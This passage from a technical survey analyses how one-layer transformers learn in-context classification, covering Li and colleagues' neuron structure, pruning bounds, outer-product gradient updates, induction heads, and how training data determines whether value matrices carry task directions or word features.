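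$$r_+ = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0 \mid 1) \qquad\qquad r_- = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0 \mid -1)$$

with output weights $+1$ and $-1$. The positive neuron receives $0.45 + 0.05 + 0.8 = 1.3$. The negative neuron receives $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output is $+1.3$, so the model gives the correct label. The table adds three other cases.

| Case | Averaged features | Averaged label | Positive neuron | Negative neuron | Output |
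|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query $\mu_1$ | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Query $\mu_1$, context labels swapped | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Query $\mu_2$ | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Uniform attention | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The features contribute 0.5 to both neurons in every row of the table. With uniform attention, the two labels cancel and only this contribution remains, so the neurons are equally active and the output is zero.

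More generally, let $c \ge 0$ be the contribution of the features and $s$ that of the averaged label. The output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - s) = \begin{cases} 2s & \text{if } |s| \le c \\ s + \mathrm{sign}(s)\, c & \text{if } |s| > c \end{cases}$$

The output always has the same sign as $s$, while $c$ changes its size. Without the feature part, the output in the first case would be 0.8 instead of 1.3. The model has no bias terms, but the feature part acts as one and helps the output reach the size of 1 that the hinge loss requires.

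This also explains why the feature part can be useful here, although it was useless in the regression models of He and colleagues. If the neurons were linear, the output would be $(c + s) - (c - s) = 2s$, and $c$ would cancel. The ReLU prevents this cancellation whenever it sets one neuron's output to zero.

### Patterns that never appeared in training

Li and colleagues also prove that the trained model can handle new relevant patterns, provided that each is a combination of trained ones with coefficients that sum to at least 1:

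$$\mu' = \sum_{j=1}^{M_1} k_j\, \mu_j, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{M_1} k_j \ge 1$$

The new patterns must be orthogonal to each other and have the same length as the old ones, and new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of old irrelevant ones.

The proof requires the condition on $S$ for the neurons, not for attention. The attention score of a match depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 for any pattern of the right length. But a neuron's feature part responds to each trained pattern with the same strength $c$, so it responds to $\mu'$ with strength $Sc$. If $S$ is at least 1, this contribution is at least as large as in training, and the output stays large enough to keep the hinge loss small.

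Suppose instead that the prompt in the two-neuron example contains the new patterns $\mu_1' = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, with $S = 1.4$, and $\mu_2' = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, with $S = 0.2$. The prompt labels them $+1$ and $-1$, and attention again puts a weight of 0.9 on the matching example. For the query $\mu_1'$, the features contribute 0.64 and the output is $+1.44$. For $\mu_2'$, they contribute 0.16 and the output is $-0.96$. The second answer has the correct sign, but its magnitude is below 1, so it incurs a hinge loss of 0.04. In this simplified model, a sum between 0 and 1 weakens the answer without reversing it. A sufficiently negative sum could make both neurons inactive.

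Li and colleagues tested the condition on a larger model, a version of GPT-2 with three layers and two heads. They set $S = \sqrt 2$ for two of the three new patterns and varied it for the third. Classification error stayed below 1% when $S$ was at least 1 and rose when it was lower. They take this as evidence that the condition is necessary, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient. Under the one-layer mechanism, a lower $S$ should make answers weaker rather than wrong. The errors in GPT-2 therefore suggest that something else also goes wrong, perhaps in attention, which the experiment did not examine.

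Deng and colleagues show how attention can fail on a combination of trained patterns. In their one-layer regression model, a pair of different patterns has a negative attention score after training, $1/(K-1)$ as large as the score of a matching pair, where $K$ is the number of patterns. If the query is the average of all $K$ patterns, rescaled to the usual length, its score with any trained pattern combines one match and $K-1$ mismatches, which cancel exactly. All scores are then zero, so attention is uniform and the model does no better than random guessing.

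The same direction should be an easy case under Li and colleagues' condition, because its coefficients sum to $\sqrt{M_1}$, the maximum for a combination of this length. The theorems do not contradict each other, since Deng and colleagues train a single merged key-query matrix on a different task. But in their proof, Li and colleagues bound each score between different patterns at order $1/M_1$ of the score for a matching pair, and then neglect these scores. A query spread over all $M_1$ patterns adds up about $M_1$ of them, so the bound does not rule out the cancellation. Li and colleagues' result looks safer for combinations of a few patterns, such as the two to four used in the GPT-2 test.

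### Removing neurons

Because the rows divide into large and small, pruning, which removes weights after training to reduce the compute a model needs, should do little harm if it removes only the small neurons. Li and colleagues prove that removing all of the small neurons leaves a loss of at most order $\epsilon + 1/\sqrt{M_1}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error in training. Removing a fraction $R$ of the large neurons gives a loss of at least order $R + 1/(\alpha' M_1)$, where $\alpha'$ is the test-time counterpart of $\alpha$.

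The second bound holds because large neurons with the same output sign are nearly copies of each other, so removing a fraction $R$ of them shrinks the output to about $1 - R$ of its former size. The hinge loss then rises to about $R$, even if every answer still has the correct sign. So the theorem guarantees a weaker output but does not predict how many answers become wrong.

The experiment measured how often a one-layer model, trained on the 30 patterns described earlier, gave wrong answers on new patterns. About 15% of the neurons were small. Pruning these did not increase the error, but then pruning the large ones raised it steadily. Pruned models also did better when more of the prompt's examples contained a deciding pattern.

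Pruning experiments on pretrained language models provide a loose parallel. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) finds that pruning degrades fact recall before it degrades in-context learning. This is consistent with an in-context mechanism that survives the loss of many weights, but it is not evidence that the surviving weights have the form in Proposition 4.5.

### Later proofs and remaining limits

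Li and colleagues assume orthogonal patterns and two labels with exactly opposite embeddings. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning*, relax both assumptions. Their inputs contain concepts, such as the category of an organism. Each concept has two partly overlapping input patterns and two partly overlapping label vectors, $q_k^+$ and $q_k^-$. Bu, Huang and colleagues train with the cross-entropy loss common in practice and prove that the test error falls exponentially with the number of training steps.

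Overlapping label vectors have a shared part and a part that tells them apart:

$$c_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_k^+ + q_k^-) \qquad\qquad d_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_k^+ - q_k^-)$$

A neuron's response to a label is a common term plus a term whose sign depends on the label. After training, the common term is at most the size of the signed term. Proposition 4.5 has a similar division, but there the common part comes from the features. The labels cannot supply it because $q$ and $-q$ average to zero. Bu and colleagues fix all feature entries in the value and neuron weights at zero, so their proof cannot show that training would produce a feature part. It does show that neurons can learn to classify without one, which agrees with the formula above when $c = 0$.

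Their model also generalises to new combinations. In one simulation, they took two concepts and swapped the parts that distinguish each concept's two input patterns, and the trained model could still perform the task. Their theorem allows combinations with non-negative coefficients, subject to conditions on length, so it also covers only some directions in the space of trained patterns.

Other work changes the data or the architecture. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2024) proves convergence for a single-layer transformer whose inputs come from Gaussian clusters, with two or more classes, instead of a finite set of orthogonal patterns. *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (2024) studies prompts with worked reasoning steps, some of them inaccurate, but keeps the simplified model and the orthogonal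 patterns.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, study relevant and irrelevant patterns in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that processes long texts with less computation. They add outliers, which are examples with an extra pattern and a random label, such as a boring film labelled positive because it is a James Bond film. The part of Mamba that acts like attention learns to select examples with the query's relevant pattern, and a gate learns to suppress outliers and favour examples near the query. A linear-attention transformer without this gate generalises only if fewer than half of the examples are outliers, whereas Mamba can generalise even when the fraction is close to 1. The labels in this model enter the output directly, without passing through a trained value matrix or neurons, so the result extends the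 account of how examples are selected but not the account of $W_O W_V$. The researchers also report that sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, fit the assumption that inputs are combinations of orthogonal patterns, which makes the assumption more credible for text, at least for sentiment.

All the transformer and Mamba proofs described here for this kind of pattern data cover only one-layer models and prompts in which each label already shares a column with its input. Li and colleagues outline why the same mechanism should appear with several heads, and with several patterns per label, but leave the general analysis to future work.

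The larger difficulty in applying this to language models is that, as noted earlier, $W_O$ here belongs to the feed-forward layer. Proposition 4.5 is equally compatible with a head that passes on the whole column and one that keeps only $\bar\mu$ and $q$. The model also has no residual stream, so its neurons receive only the output of attention. In a language model they would also receive the query's own vector and everything earlier layers had added to it, and a constant contribution like $\bar\mu$'s could come from any of these or from a bias term. The label direction is more likely to carry over, because the answer has to depend on the labels in the prompt whatever else the neurons receive.

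## Why gradient descent puts pattern and label directions into the weights

The loss function in Li and colleagues' model scores only the final answer. It has no term for the average relevant pattern or the label direction, yet training turns the large neurons towards both. The explanation depends on which vectors each training step adds to the weights and which of them cancel over many prompts.

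### What one training step adds

Write $\bar p$ for a head's attention-weighted average of the prompt's columns and $M$ for its output-value map, so that the head's output is $h = M\bar p$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, which plays the part of an output error. A small change $dM$ in the map changes the output by $dM\,\bar p$ and the loss by $g^\top dM\,\bar p$. With step size $\eta$, this gives

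$$\nabla_M L = g\,\bar p^\top, \qquad M \leftarrow M - \eta\, g\,\bar p^\top$$

The matrix $g\,\bar p^\top$ is an outer product, so it maps a vector $v$ to $g$ multiplied by the overlap $\bar p \cdot v$. Each step therefore links one input direction (the average that attention produced) to one output direction (the correction that lowers the loss).

In practice, training adjusts $W_O$ and $W_V$ separately. To first order in $\eta$, their product then changes by

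$$-\eta\left( g\,\bar p^\top W_V^\top W_V + W_O W_O^\top g\,\bar p^\top \right)$$

These are outer products of the same two vectors, with the current weights applied to one of them. In Li and colleagues' set-up, $W_V$ starts as $\delta$ times the identity, so the first term is initially $\delta^2 g\,\bar p^\top$.

In that model, $W_O$ belongs to the neurons, so $g$ has one entry per neuron. While the hinge loss is positive, this entry is $-z a_i$ for an active neuron and zero for an inactive one. Here $z = \pm 1$ is the correct label and $a_i$ is the neuron's output weight. The first term therefore adds a multiple of $z a_i \bar p$ to the row of every active neuron.

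In the example from the first section, the averaged column was $(0.9, 0.1, 0 \mid 0.8)$ and the correct label was $+1$. A positive neuron moves towards this vector. With the context labels swapped, the column is $(0.9, 0.1, 0 \mid -0.8)$ and the correct label is $-1$, so the neuron moves by $(-0.9, -0.1, 0 \mid 0.8)$. If the neuron is active on both prompts, the feature parts cancel and the label parts add up to 1.6.

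### Balanced tasks

This cancellation depends on the balance requirement from the previous section (Condition 3.2 in Li and colleagues' paper). Each relevant pattern must have each label in $|\mathcal{T}_{tr}|/M_1$ of the $|\mathcal{T}_{tr}|$ training tasks, and $|\mathcal{T}_{tr}|/M_1$ must be at least one.

Three tasks are enough for three patterns. The table shows how each query pushes a positive neuron that is active on it. To keep the entries simple, we assume attention is already sharp, so the averaged column contains only the query's pattern and its label.

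| Training task | Query | Correct label | Push on features | Push on label part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1 \to +1$, $\mu_2 \to -1$ | $\mu_1$ | +1 | $+\mu_1$ | $+q$ |
| | $\mu_2$ | −1 | $-\mu_2$ | $+q$ |
| $\mu_2 \to +1$, $\mu_3 \to -1$ | $\mu_2$ | +1 | $+\mu_2$ | $+q$ |
| | $\mu_3$ | −1 | $-\mu_3$ | $+q$ |
| $\mu_3 \to +1$, $\mu_1 \to -1$ | $\mu_3$ | +1 | $+\mu_3$ | $+q$ |
| | $\mu_1$ | −1 | $-\mu_1$ | $+q$ |

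A neuron that is active in all six cases gains $6q$ in its label part and nothing in its feature part. The input alone does not predict the answer, so the feature updates cancel and only the context labels have a net effect on the weights. The same cancellation removed the feature weights from He and colleagues' regression models.

### Uniform attention gives no label signal

The table assumes sharp attention, which training has to produce. If attention were exactly uniform, $\bar p$ would be the average of the examples, whatever the query. Its label part would be zero in a context with as many positive as negative labels, and any chance imbalance would be unrelated to which pattern the query contains. The correct label $z$ would therefore be independent of $\bar p$, and the average of $z\bar p$ would be zero for every neuron.

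A slight preference for similar inputs is enough to break this deadlock. Li and colleagues start the query and key matrices as $\delta$ times the identity on the features, with $\delta$ at most 0.2. An example that shares the query's relevant pattern then scores about $\delta^2\beta^2$ higher than the others, where $\beta$ is the length of a pattern. If each deciding pattern appears in a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the examples and the other labels average out, the averaged label is $z s q$, with

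$$s = \frac{\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(e^{\delta^2\beta^2} - 1\right)}{1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(e^{\delta^2\beta^2} - 1\right)}$$

This ignores the small contribution of irrelevant patterns to the scores. With $\delta = 0.2$ and the experimental values $\beta = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the score difference is 0.36 and $s$ is about 0.15. The signal is weak, but it accumulates because it has the right sign on every prompt.

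Since $s$ is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, training should take longer when fewer examples are informative. Li and colleagues' theorem requires a number of training steps that scales as $\alpha^{-2/3}$, and their simulations show the same scaling.

### How neurons acquire the average pattern

In the table, every update that subtracts a pattern comes from a prompt with the label $-1$. Once a positive neuron's label part is large enough, the ReLU switches the neuron off on those prompts. The updates from the three remaining prompts add up to $\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \mu_3 = 3\bar\mu$ in the features and $3q$ in the label part. A negative neuron is active on the three prompts with the label $-1$. Its output weight reverses the updates, so it gains $3\bar\mu$ in the features and $-3q$ in the label part. These are the directions in Proposition 4.5.

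Li and colleagues' proof, given in their appendix, starts from what they call lucky neurons. For a prompt with the label $+1$, these are the positive neurons whose randomly initialized feature and label parts both overlap positively with the attention output. By symmetry, about one neuron in eight should be lucky. They prove that a constant fraction of neurons are lucky and that these stay active on prompts with their own label.

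A lucky start seems to matter less than the proof suggests. At first the averaged label is much shorter than the averaged features, so a neuron's activity depends mainly on the features. Every prompt that activates the neuron pushes its label part the right way, because $z$ and the averaged label change sign together. Li and colleagues bound the growth of the remaining neurons by arguing that $z$ is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, but this cancels only the pushes on the feature part, not those on the label part. About half of all neurons start with a label part that points the wrong way, yet only about 15% were small in the pruning experiment, so many of the neurons that start the wrong way probably recover.

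The proof also appears to overstate the size of the feature part, though this does not affect its direction. Every positive case in the table adds the same $q$ but a different pattern, so a neuron's response to any single pattern should grow about $M_1$ times more slowly than its response to the label, up to a constant factor. The proof measures growth along a pattern and the label combined, $(\mu_j, q)$, and then assigns growth of the same order to each separately.

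Irrelevant patterns stay out of the neurons because their coefficient $\kappa$ is positive as often as it is negative, so their pushes average to zero even when a neuron is active on only one label. If $\kappa$ were positive on average, these patterns would enter the neurons too. Li and colleagues instead rely on rarity, since each irrelevant pattern appears in only $1/M_2$ of the examples. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because each relevant pattern is also the query's pattern in only $1/M_1$ of the prompts, and the two fractions may be similar.

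### Attention and label weights strengthen each other

A model with two numbers shows how the weak initial signal grows. Let $w$ be the extra attention score of the matching example and $m$ the weight that the model gives to the averaged label. If the prompt has one example of each label, the averaged label is $z\tanh(w/2)$, the output is $m z\tanh(w/2)$, and the hinge loss is $1 - m\tanh(w/2)$ until it reaches zero. Gradient descent with step size 1 gives

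$$m \leftarrow m + \tanh(w/2), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \tfrac{m}{2}\left(1 - \tanh^2(w/2)\right)$$

Starting from $w = 0.36$ and $m = 0$, training runs as follows:

| Step | Label weight $m$ | Match score $w$ | Averaged label | Output for $z = +1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
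| 6 | 1.84 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.26 |

Only the label weight changes in the first step, because sharper attention can't reduce the loss until the model's output depends on the labels. After that, the label weight and the weight that sharpens attention each make the other grow faster. By step 6, the output exceeds 1, the loss is zero and training stops.

The lower bounds in Li and colleagues' proof contain the same feedback. The query and key weights grow in proportion to how strongly the neurons respond and to $\gamma$, the attention that still goes to non-matching examples. The value weights grow in proportion to $1 - \gamma$, the attention on matching examples. Sharper attention therefore helps the value weights grow, while attention changes more slowly as it approaches its final state.

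Labels have almost no effect on matching throughout training. The query's label entries are zero, so gradient descent never updates the query weights that act on labels. In the keys, $q$ and $-q$ are equally common, so their effects nearly cancel.

### Weight matrices as associative memories

An older account of the same idea treats weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors and return the second when given the first. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write such a matrix as

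$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

If the input vectors $u_i$ are orthogonal and of length 1, then $W u_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, which is the weighted sum of the vectors linked to $u_i$. Approximate orthogonality is enough. Random vectors with $d$ entries typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.09 for the 128 entries used in the experiments, which adds only a little noise.

Their Lemma 2 describes what gradient descent stores when an input mixes useful and useless parts. For $N$ equally likely answers and weights that start at zero, one step with the usual cross-entropy loss gives

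$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} v_k \left(\bar x^{(k)} - \bar x\right)^\top$$

where $v_k$ is the output vector for answer $k$, $\bar x^{(k)}$ is the average input when $k$ is correct, and $\bar x$ is the overall average. Anything that is the same on average for every answer drops out. Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are the sum of a token vector and a random position vector: one idealised step is enough to classify the token and ignore the position. In the balanced tasks above, the average features are the same for both labels, so a linear layer would store only the label. Li and colleagues' neurons acquire features because the ReLU lets each neuron learn from only some of the prompts.

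Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of characters with the statistics of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, a few trigger characters were always followed by a particular output character, chosen anew for that sequence. The trained models used an induction head, a version of the two-layer mechanism from the first section that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Two-layer models predicted these output characters with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one-layer models.

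Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model so that each matrix had one identifiable role, and froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The key-query matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned to map characters to predictions. The output matrix could learn this mapping on its own, even though attention was still close to uniform. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that three gradient steps can build the mechanism: one on the output matrix, one on the second layer's key matrix and one on the first layer's key matrix.

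Uniform attention is enough here because the correct output character always appears earlier in the sequence, while any other character may be absent. The average therefore contains more of the correct answer than usual. A balanced two-label prompt always contains both answers in equal amounts, so the same average can't show which one is correct. The output side learns first in both tasks, but the balanced task also needs some initial asymmetry.

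*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) extends the construction to models that encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Only the first layer's key matrix has to change, so the explanation of the output matrix still applies.

### Predicting the early weights of language models

The same approach can predict weights learned from ordinary text. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, expand the gradient around small or zero initial weights and keep only its leading term, the part that dominates early in training. Their transformer has attention layers, a residual stream and no feed-forward layers, and all its weights train at once. They write $V$ for a layer's output-value map and $W_O$ for the final matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$,

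$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V \approx \frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$$

$\bar B$ records which words directly follow which, relative to a uniform guess. $\bar\Phi$ records which words tend to appear anywhere before a given word in the text. In children's stories, for instance, it associates "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

Both formulas are sums of errors times inputs. At first the model predicts every word with equal probability, so the error is the actual next word minus a uniform guess. Multiplying this error by the current word and averaging over the text gives $\bar B$. For $V$, the input is the near-uniform average of the preceding words, and the error passes back through $W_O$, which is of size $s\eta$, so the formula has an extra factor of $\bar B^\top$ and the step size is squared. The leading term of the key-query weights is of order $\eta^4$, so they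 develop even later.

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on three-layer models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

| Learning rate | Training | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | lowest value over 100 epochs | 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for value, 0.9985 for output |
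| 0.05 | after 30 epochs | at least 0.9 for all weights |
| 0.05 | after 100 epochs | above 0.7 for all weights |

At the higher learning rate, the loss fell from 8.00, the level of a uniform guess, to 5.35, so the model had learned a good deal by the end. The near-perfect values come from a run with a tenth of that rate, in which the weights presumably moved much less. The theorem covers very little of this training, since its conditions hold for only the first five steps with three layers, sequences of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005. The agreement after that is an experimental result, and it is stronger than one would expect from the theorem.

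They also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with several heads per layer, feed-forward layers and public training checkpoints. They could not read its weights directly as links between words, so they compared the correlations between words implied by the weights and layer outputs with the predicted ones. The two matched closely early in training in almost every layer, then diverged, starting with the earlier layers.

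These results support the outer-product account for real text, but they don't explain in-context learning. The leading terms describe associations between words that stay fixed regardless of the task in the prompt. These terms are also identical in every layer, whereas an induction head requires one layer to match positions and another to copy content. That difference between layers must come from later, smaller terms in the expansion.

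### Relaxing the assumptions

Exact balance does not seem to be necessary. Li and colleagues also ran simulations with more than $M_1$ training tasks. They added the extra tasks at random, which would usually make the counts unequal, yet the error stayed near zero. The failures with fewer tasks could have come from unequal counts or from incomplete coverage, because some patterns then lacked one of their labels.

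A strong imbalance should have a clearer effect. If $\mu_1$ nearly always means $+1$, its gradient updates no longer cancel, and positive neurons learn $\mu_1$ as a word-level feature that predicts $+1$ without context. In a related test, Bietti and colleagues found that the model did worse on unusual outputs when the output characters in training followed the usual statistics of the text. Training on uniformly chosen outputs worked well for both usual and unusual outputs.

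The scaled-identity start is not essential either. He and colleagues' regression models started with random matrices and still learned label-only maps. The two-number model suggests why. If $w$ and $m$ are both exactly zero, neither can change, but a small nonzero value of either is enough for learning to begin. A negative value leads to a negative head like those in He and colleagues' models. Im and colleagues' model can start from zero because its residual stream gives the final output matrix an input before attention has learned anything.

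Correlated patterns weaken the initial signal. If every two relevant patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the initial difference in scores would halve from 0.36 to 0.18, and the averaged label would fall from about 0.15 to 0.07. Training should then be slower, but the features in the table would still cancel, since the cancellation doesn't depend on orthogonality. Bu and colleagues' proof allows overlapping patterns but can't confirm this, because it fixes the feature weights at zero. However, He and colleagues' maps did stay label-only when the inputs were correlated.

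The choice of optimiser could matter more. Bietti and colleagues used momentum and weight decay, which change how much each past update counts but still leave a weighted sum of outer products. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. The rescaled update may no longer be a sum of the same outer products, and entries with small but consistent gradients change faster. A slight imbalance between tasks could therefore affect the features more than it would under plain gradient descent. Pythia's developers trained it with Adam, so the close match early in its training suggests that the rescaling preserves the main directions, at least for associations between words.

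## How training data decides between task information and word-level features

In the prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", the correct answer is Beijing, which does not appear in the prompt. The examples provide only the task, "capital of", and the model has to apply it to China. Attention therefore needs to pass on a task direction, the part that all the examples share. Tokyo and Paris also have word-level features that distinguish them, and passing those on would make the model more likely to answer with the wrong city.

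Training data can determine whether a value matrix learns task information or word-level features, according to *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025). Bu, Huang and colleagues, who also proved the earlier result on overlapping labels, train the same small model twice, once on prompts of word-label pairs and once on question-answer sentences. It learns to pass on only the task information when trained on the question-answer sentences, but not when trained on the word-label pairs.

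### The answer as query plus task

In their data, each task $k$ has a task direction $a_k$ and a word feature $b_k$. All these vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Apart from some noise, a word $x$ and its label $y$ are

$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k, \qquad y = a_k \pm b_k$$

with the same sign in both. For "capital of", say that Japan and Tokyo have $+b$ and that China and Beijing have $-b$. A word and its label then differ almost exactly by $a$, so adding $a$ to any country gives roughly its capital. The model of the data follows a pattern that Bu and colleagues plotted in GPT-2 medium, where one vector per task roughly turned countries into capitals and creatures into their places of origin.

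The transformer has a single softmax attention layer, and words and labels are separate tokens. It scales the attention output to length 1 and adds the query:

$$h = \frac{\sum_j A_j W_V x_j}{\big\lVert \sum_j A_j W_V x_j \big\rVert} + x_{\text{query}}$$

The sum covers every token before the query but not the query itself. The output matrix is the identity, so $W_V$ is the whole output-value map. Bu and colleagues call this map the MLP, although the model has no separate feed-forward layer. The model's answer is the vocabulary entry whose vector, also scaled to length 1, has the largest inner product with $h$.

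The table shows how this works for the query "Japan". The vocabulary also contains the bare task direction, which corresponds to a word like "capital".

| Attention output | $h$ | Score of Tokyo | Score of Japan | Score of "capital" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0.1a + b$ | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Japan |
| $a$ | $1.1a + b$ | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Tokyo |
| $0.6a - 0.8b$ | $0.7a + 0.2b$ | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.70 | "capital" |
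| $0.6a + 0.8b$ | $0.7a + 1.8b$ | 1.77 | 1.86 | 0.70 | Japan |

Without attention, the model repeats the query. Adding the task direction corrects this, but a large enough word feature makes the answer wrong, whether its sign is positive or negative. Smaller amounts leave the answer correct. For example, with $0.8a - 0.6b$, Tokyo still has the highest score, 0.92 to 0.90.

### Three training sets

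Bu and colleagues compare three kinds of training data:

- **Word-label prompts** list pairs such as Japan Tokyo and end with a query word.
- **Question-answer sentences** contain one question, such as "What is the capital of Japan?", and its answer. One token before the final word contains $a_k$, and the others are filler that has nothing to do with the task.
- **Prompts made of questions** use several complete questions with their answers as the examples, followed by a new question.

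They prove that in all three cases the value matrix grows along the task directions, so it passes $a_k$ through. When the model is trained on word-label prompts or prompts made of questions, the matrix also grows along some of the $b_k$, to a comparable size. The attention output then mixes $a_k$ with these word-level features, and the test error stays at a constant level. After training on question-answer sentences, the output is close to $a_k$ alone, and the test error can be made as small as desired, even on word-label prompts, if the noise is low and the prompt has enough examples.

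The simulations used two tasks, 100 filler tokens and 200 training samples. Both models trained on prompts still had a test error of about 0.2 after 5,000 epochs. Training on question-answer sentences lasted only 2,000 epochs, and that model's error fell quickly to zero.

A value matrix that drops word features also generalises well. The theorem covers test prompts containing words whose features never occurred in training. New task directions are more restricted, as each must be a combination of trained ones with non-negative coefficients. The attention output also still gives the right answer when added to a different query from the same task.

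### What each dataset does to the value gradient

Because the model scales its attention output to length 1, the outer-product update from the previous section takes a slightly different form:

$$\Delta W_V = \frac{\eta}{\lVert W_V \bar p \rVert}\; r\, \bar p^\top$$

Here $\bar p$ is the attention-weighted average of the tokens before the query. The correction $r$ is the correct answer's vector minus the model's average prediction, with the component along the current attention output removed. That component would only change the output's length, and the normalisation cancels any such change.

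In a question-answer sentence, $\bar p$ contains $a_k$ and filler. The correct answer is $a_k \pm b_k$, so every sentence on the task strengthens the link from $a_k$ to $a_k$. Each sentence also pushes the link from $a_k$ to $b_k$ up or down, depending on the answer, and these pushes cancel if both answers are equally common. No link can start from $b_k$, because only the query contains it and attention leaves out the query.

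In a word-label prompt, the examples also add $b_k$ to $\bar p$. With uniform attention, $\bar p$ is about $0.55\,a_k + \bar s\, b_k$, where $\bar s$ is the average sign of the examples. When most examples are of Japan's kind, the step strengthens the link from $b_k$ to $b_k$ if the query is also of Japan's kind and weakens it if the query is of China's kind. The signs of the examples and the query are independent, so the two cases are equally likely and their effects average to zero.

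However, they don't cancel exactly in a finite training set. Bu and colleagues draw the training samples once and reuse them in every epoch, so the same remainder recurs each time. The loss does little to stop this. All the scores are bounded, and with 114 vocabulary entries even a perfect attention output gives the correct answer a probability of only about 4%, so predictions never become confident enough to make the correction small.

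This chance effect is less permanent than the proof suggests. The proof relies on a lemma stating that, for at least one task, the number of samples with a given answer differs from its expected value by at least 0.5%, however large the training set is. But a typical percentage deviation is 0.5% with 40,000 samples per answer, and it shrinks further as the training set grows. The lemma also covers only the number of samples with each answer, while the gradient depends on whether the signs of the examples agree with the sign of the query.

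A rough estimate suggests that the effect starts out small even in the simulation. Over each task's roughly 100 prompts, with about 15 examples each, the pushes from $a_k$ to $a_k$ add up to about 55 in arbitrary units, while the chance remainder for $b_k$ is typically 2 or 3. It isn't clear how this initial difference of 5% leads to a 20% error rate. The simulation therefore provides better evidence than the proof does that word features can enter the value matrix, and the problem should fade with more data or with fresh samples at every step.

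This also helps to explain why the models in earlier sections learned well from labelled examples. He et al. and Li et al. gave their models tasks in which the labels in the prompt determine the answer, so the models should pass on what distinguishes one label from another. In the capital-city task, the query provides that information, and the corresponding information from the examples only interferes.

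### How much the question gives away

The question-answer sentences contain $a_k$ as its own token, and the same vector separates each word from its label. The value matrix therefore only has to learn to pass $a_k$ through unchanged. In a real language model, the vector for "capital" need not equal the vector that turns Japan into Tokyo. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the two do not match exactly in the language models that inspired their work. Their theorem explains how training can select a task direction that already exists, but not how such a direction arises.

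Naming the task is not enough to prevent the mixture. The prompts made of questions name it in every example, but training on them failed in the same way as training on word-label prompts. The difference is that their examples contain word features. The sentence doesn't have to be a question, since a statement such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" has the same structure. Ordinary text contains many such statements, but also lists and tables of pairs, and Bu and colleagues did not train on both kinds of text together.

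The most fragile assumption may be that the query does not attend to itself, since in most language models every token can. If the query attended to itself, its own $b_k$ would enter $\bar p$, and the sign of $b_k$ would always agree with the correct answer. Even question-answer sentences would then strengthen the link from $b_k$ to $b_k$, unless attention learned to avoid the query. This would do no harm within a single sentence, where the extra feature is the correct one, but on a word-label prompt the same link would also pass on the examples' features.

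### Words that belong to several tasks

A word usually belongs to more than one task. China can be paired with Beijing (its capital), Panda (its national symbol) or Peony (its national flower). In the full data model, each word in a prompt contains features of the task that all the examples share, and contains features of each other task with probability $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of tasks. The shared task dominates the average because it appears more often than the others. If a prompt contains up to three shared tasks, the attention output becomes a weighted mixture of their directions.

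This idea comes from the 2024 model of Bu and colleagues. In that model, the vector for "dog", for instance, has one part that marks it as an animal rather than a plant, and another that marks it as a mammal rather than a fish or bird. All pairs in a prompt share at least one concept, and what they share determines which part of the query matters.

The earlier model could not have shown the contrast between task directions and word features, because it uses the stacked format with a fixed value matrix that passes on only labels. Its correct label is also always one that the examples can contain. The 2025 model puts words and labels in the same space and trains the value matrix, so training has to separate the task from the word.

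### Frequent associations in the feed-forward layer

The 2025 model has no feed-forward layer, so it has to store everything it learns in its attention weights. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, study what feed-forward and attention layers each learn when a model has both. They focus on a common problem in language models: after "Madrid is located in", the word "the" is a likely continuation, but it gives no information about Madrid.

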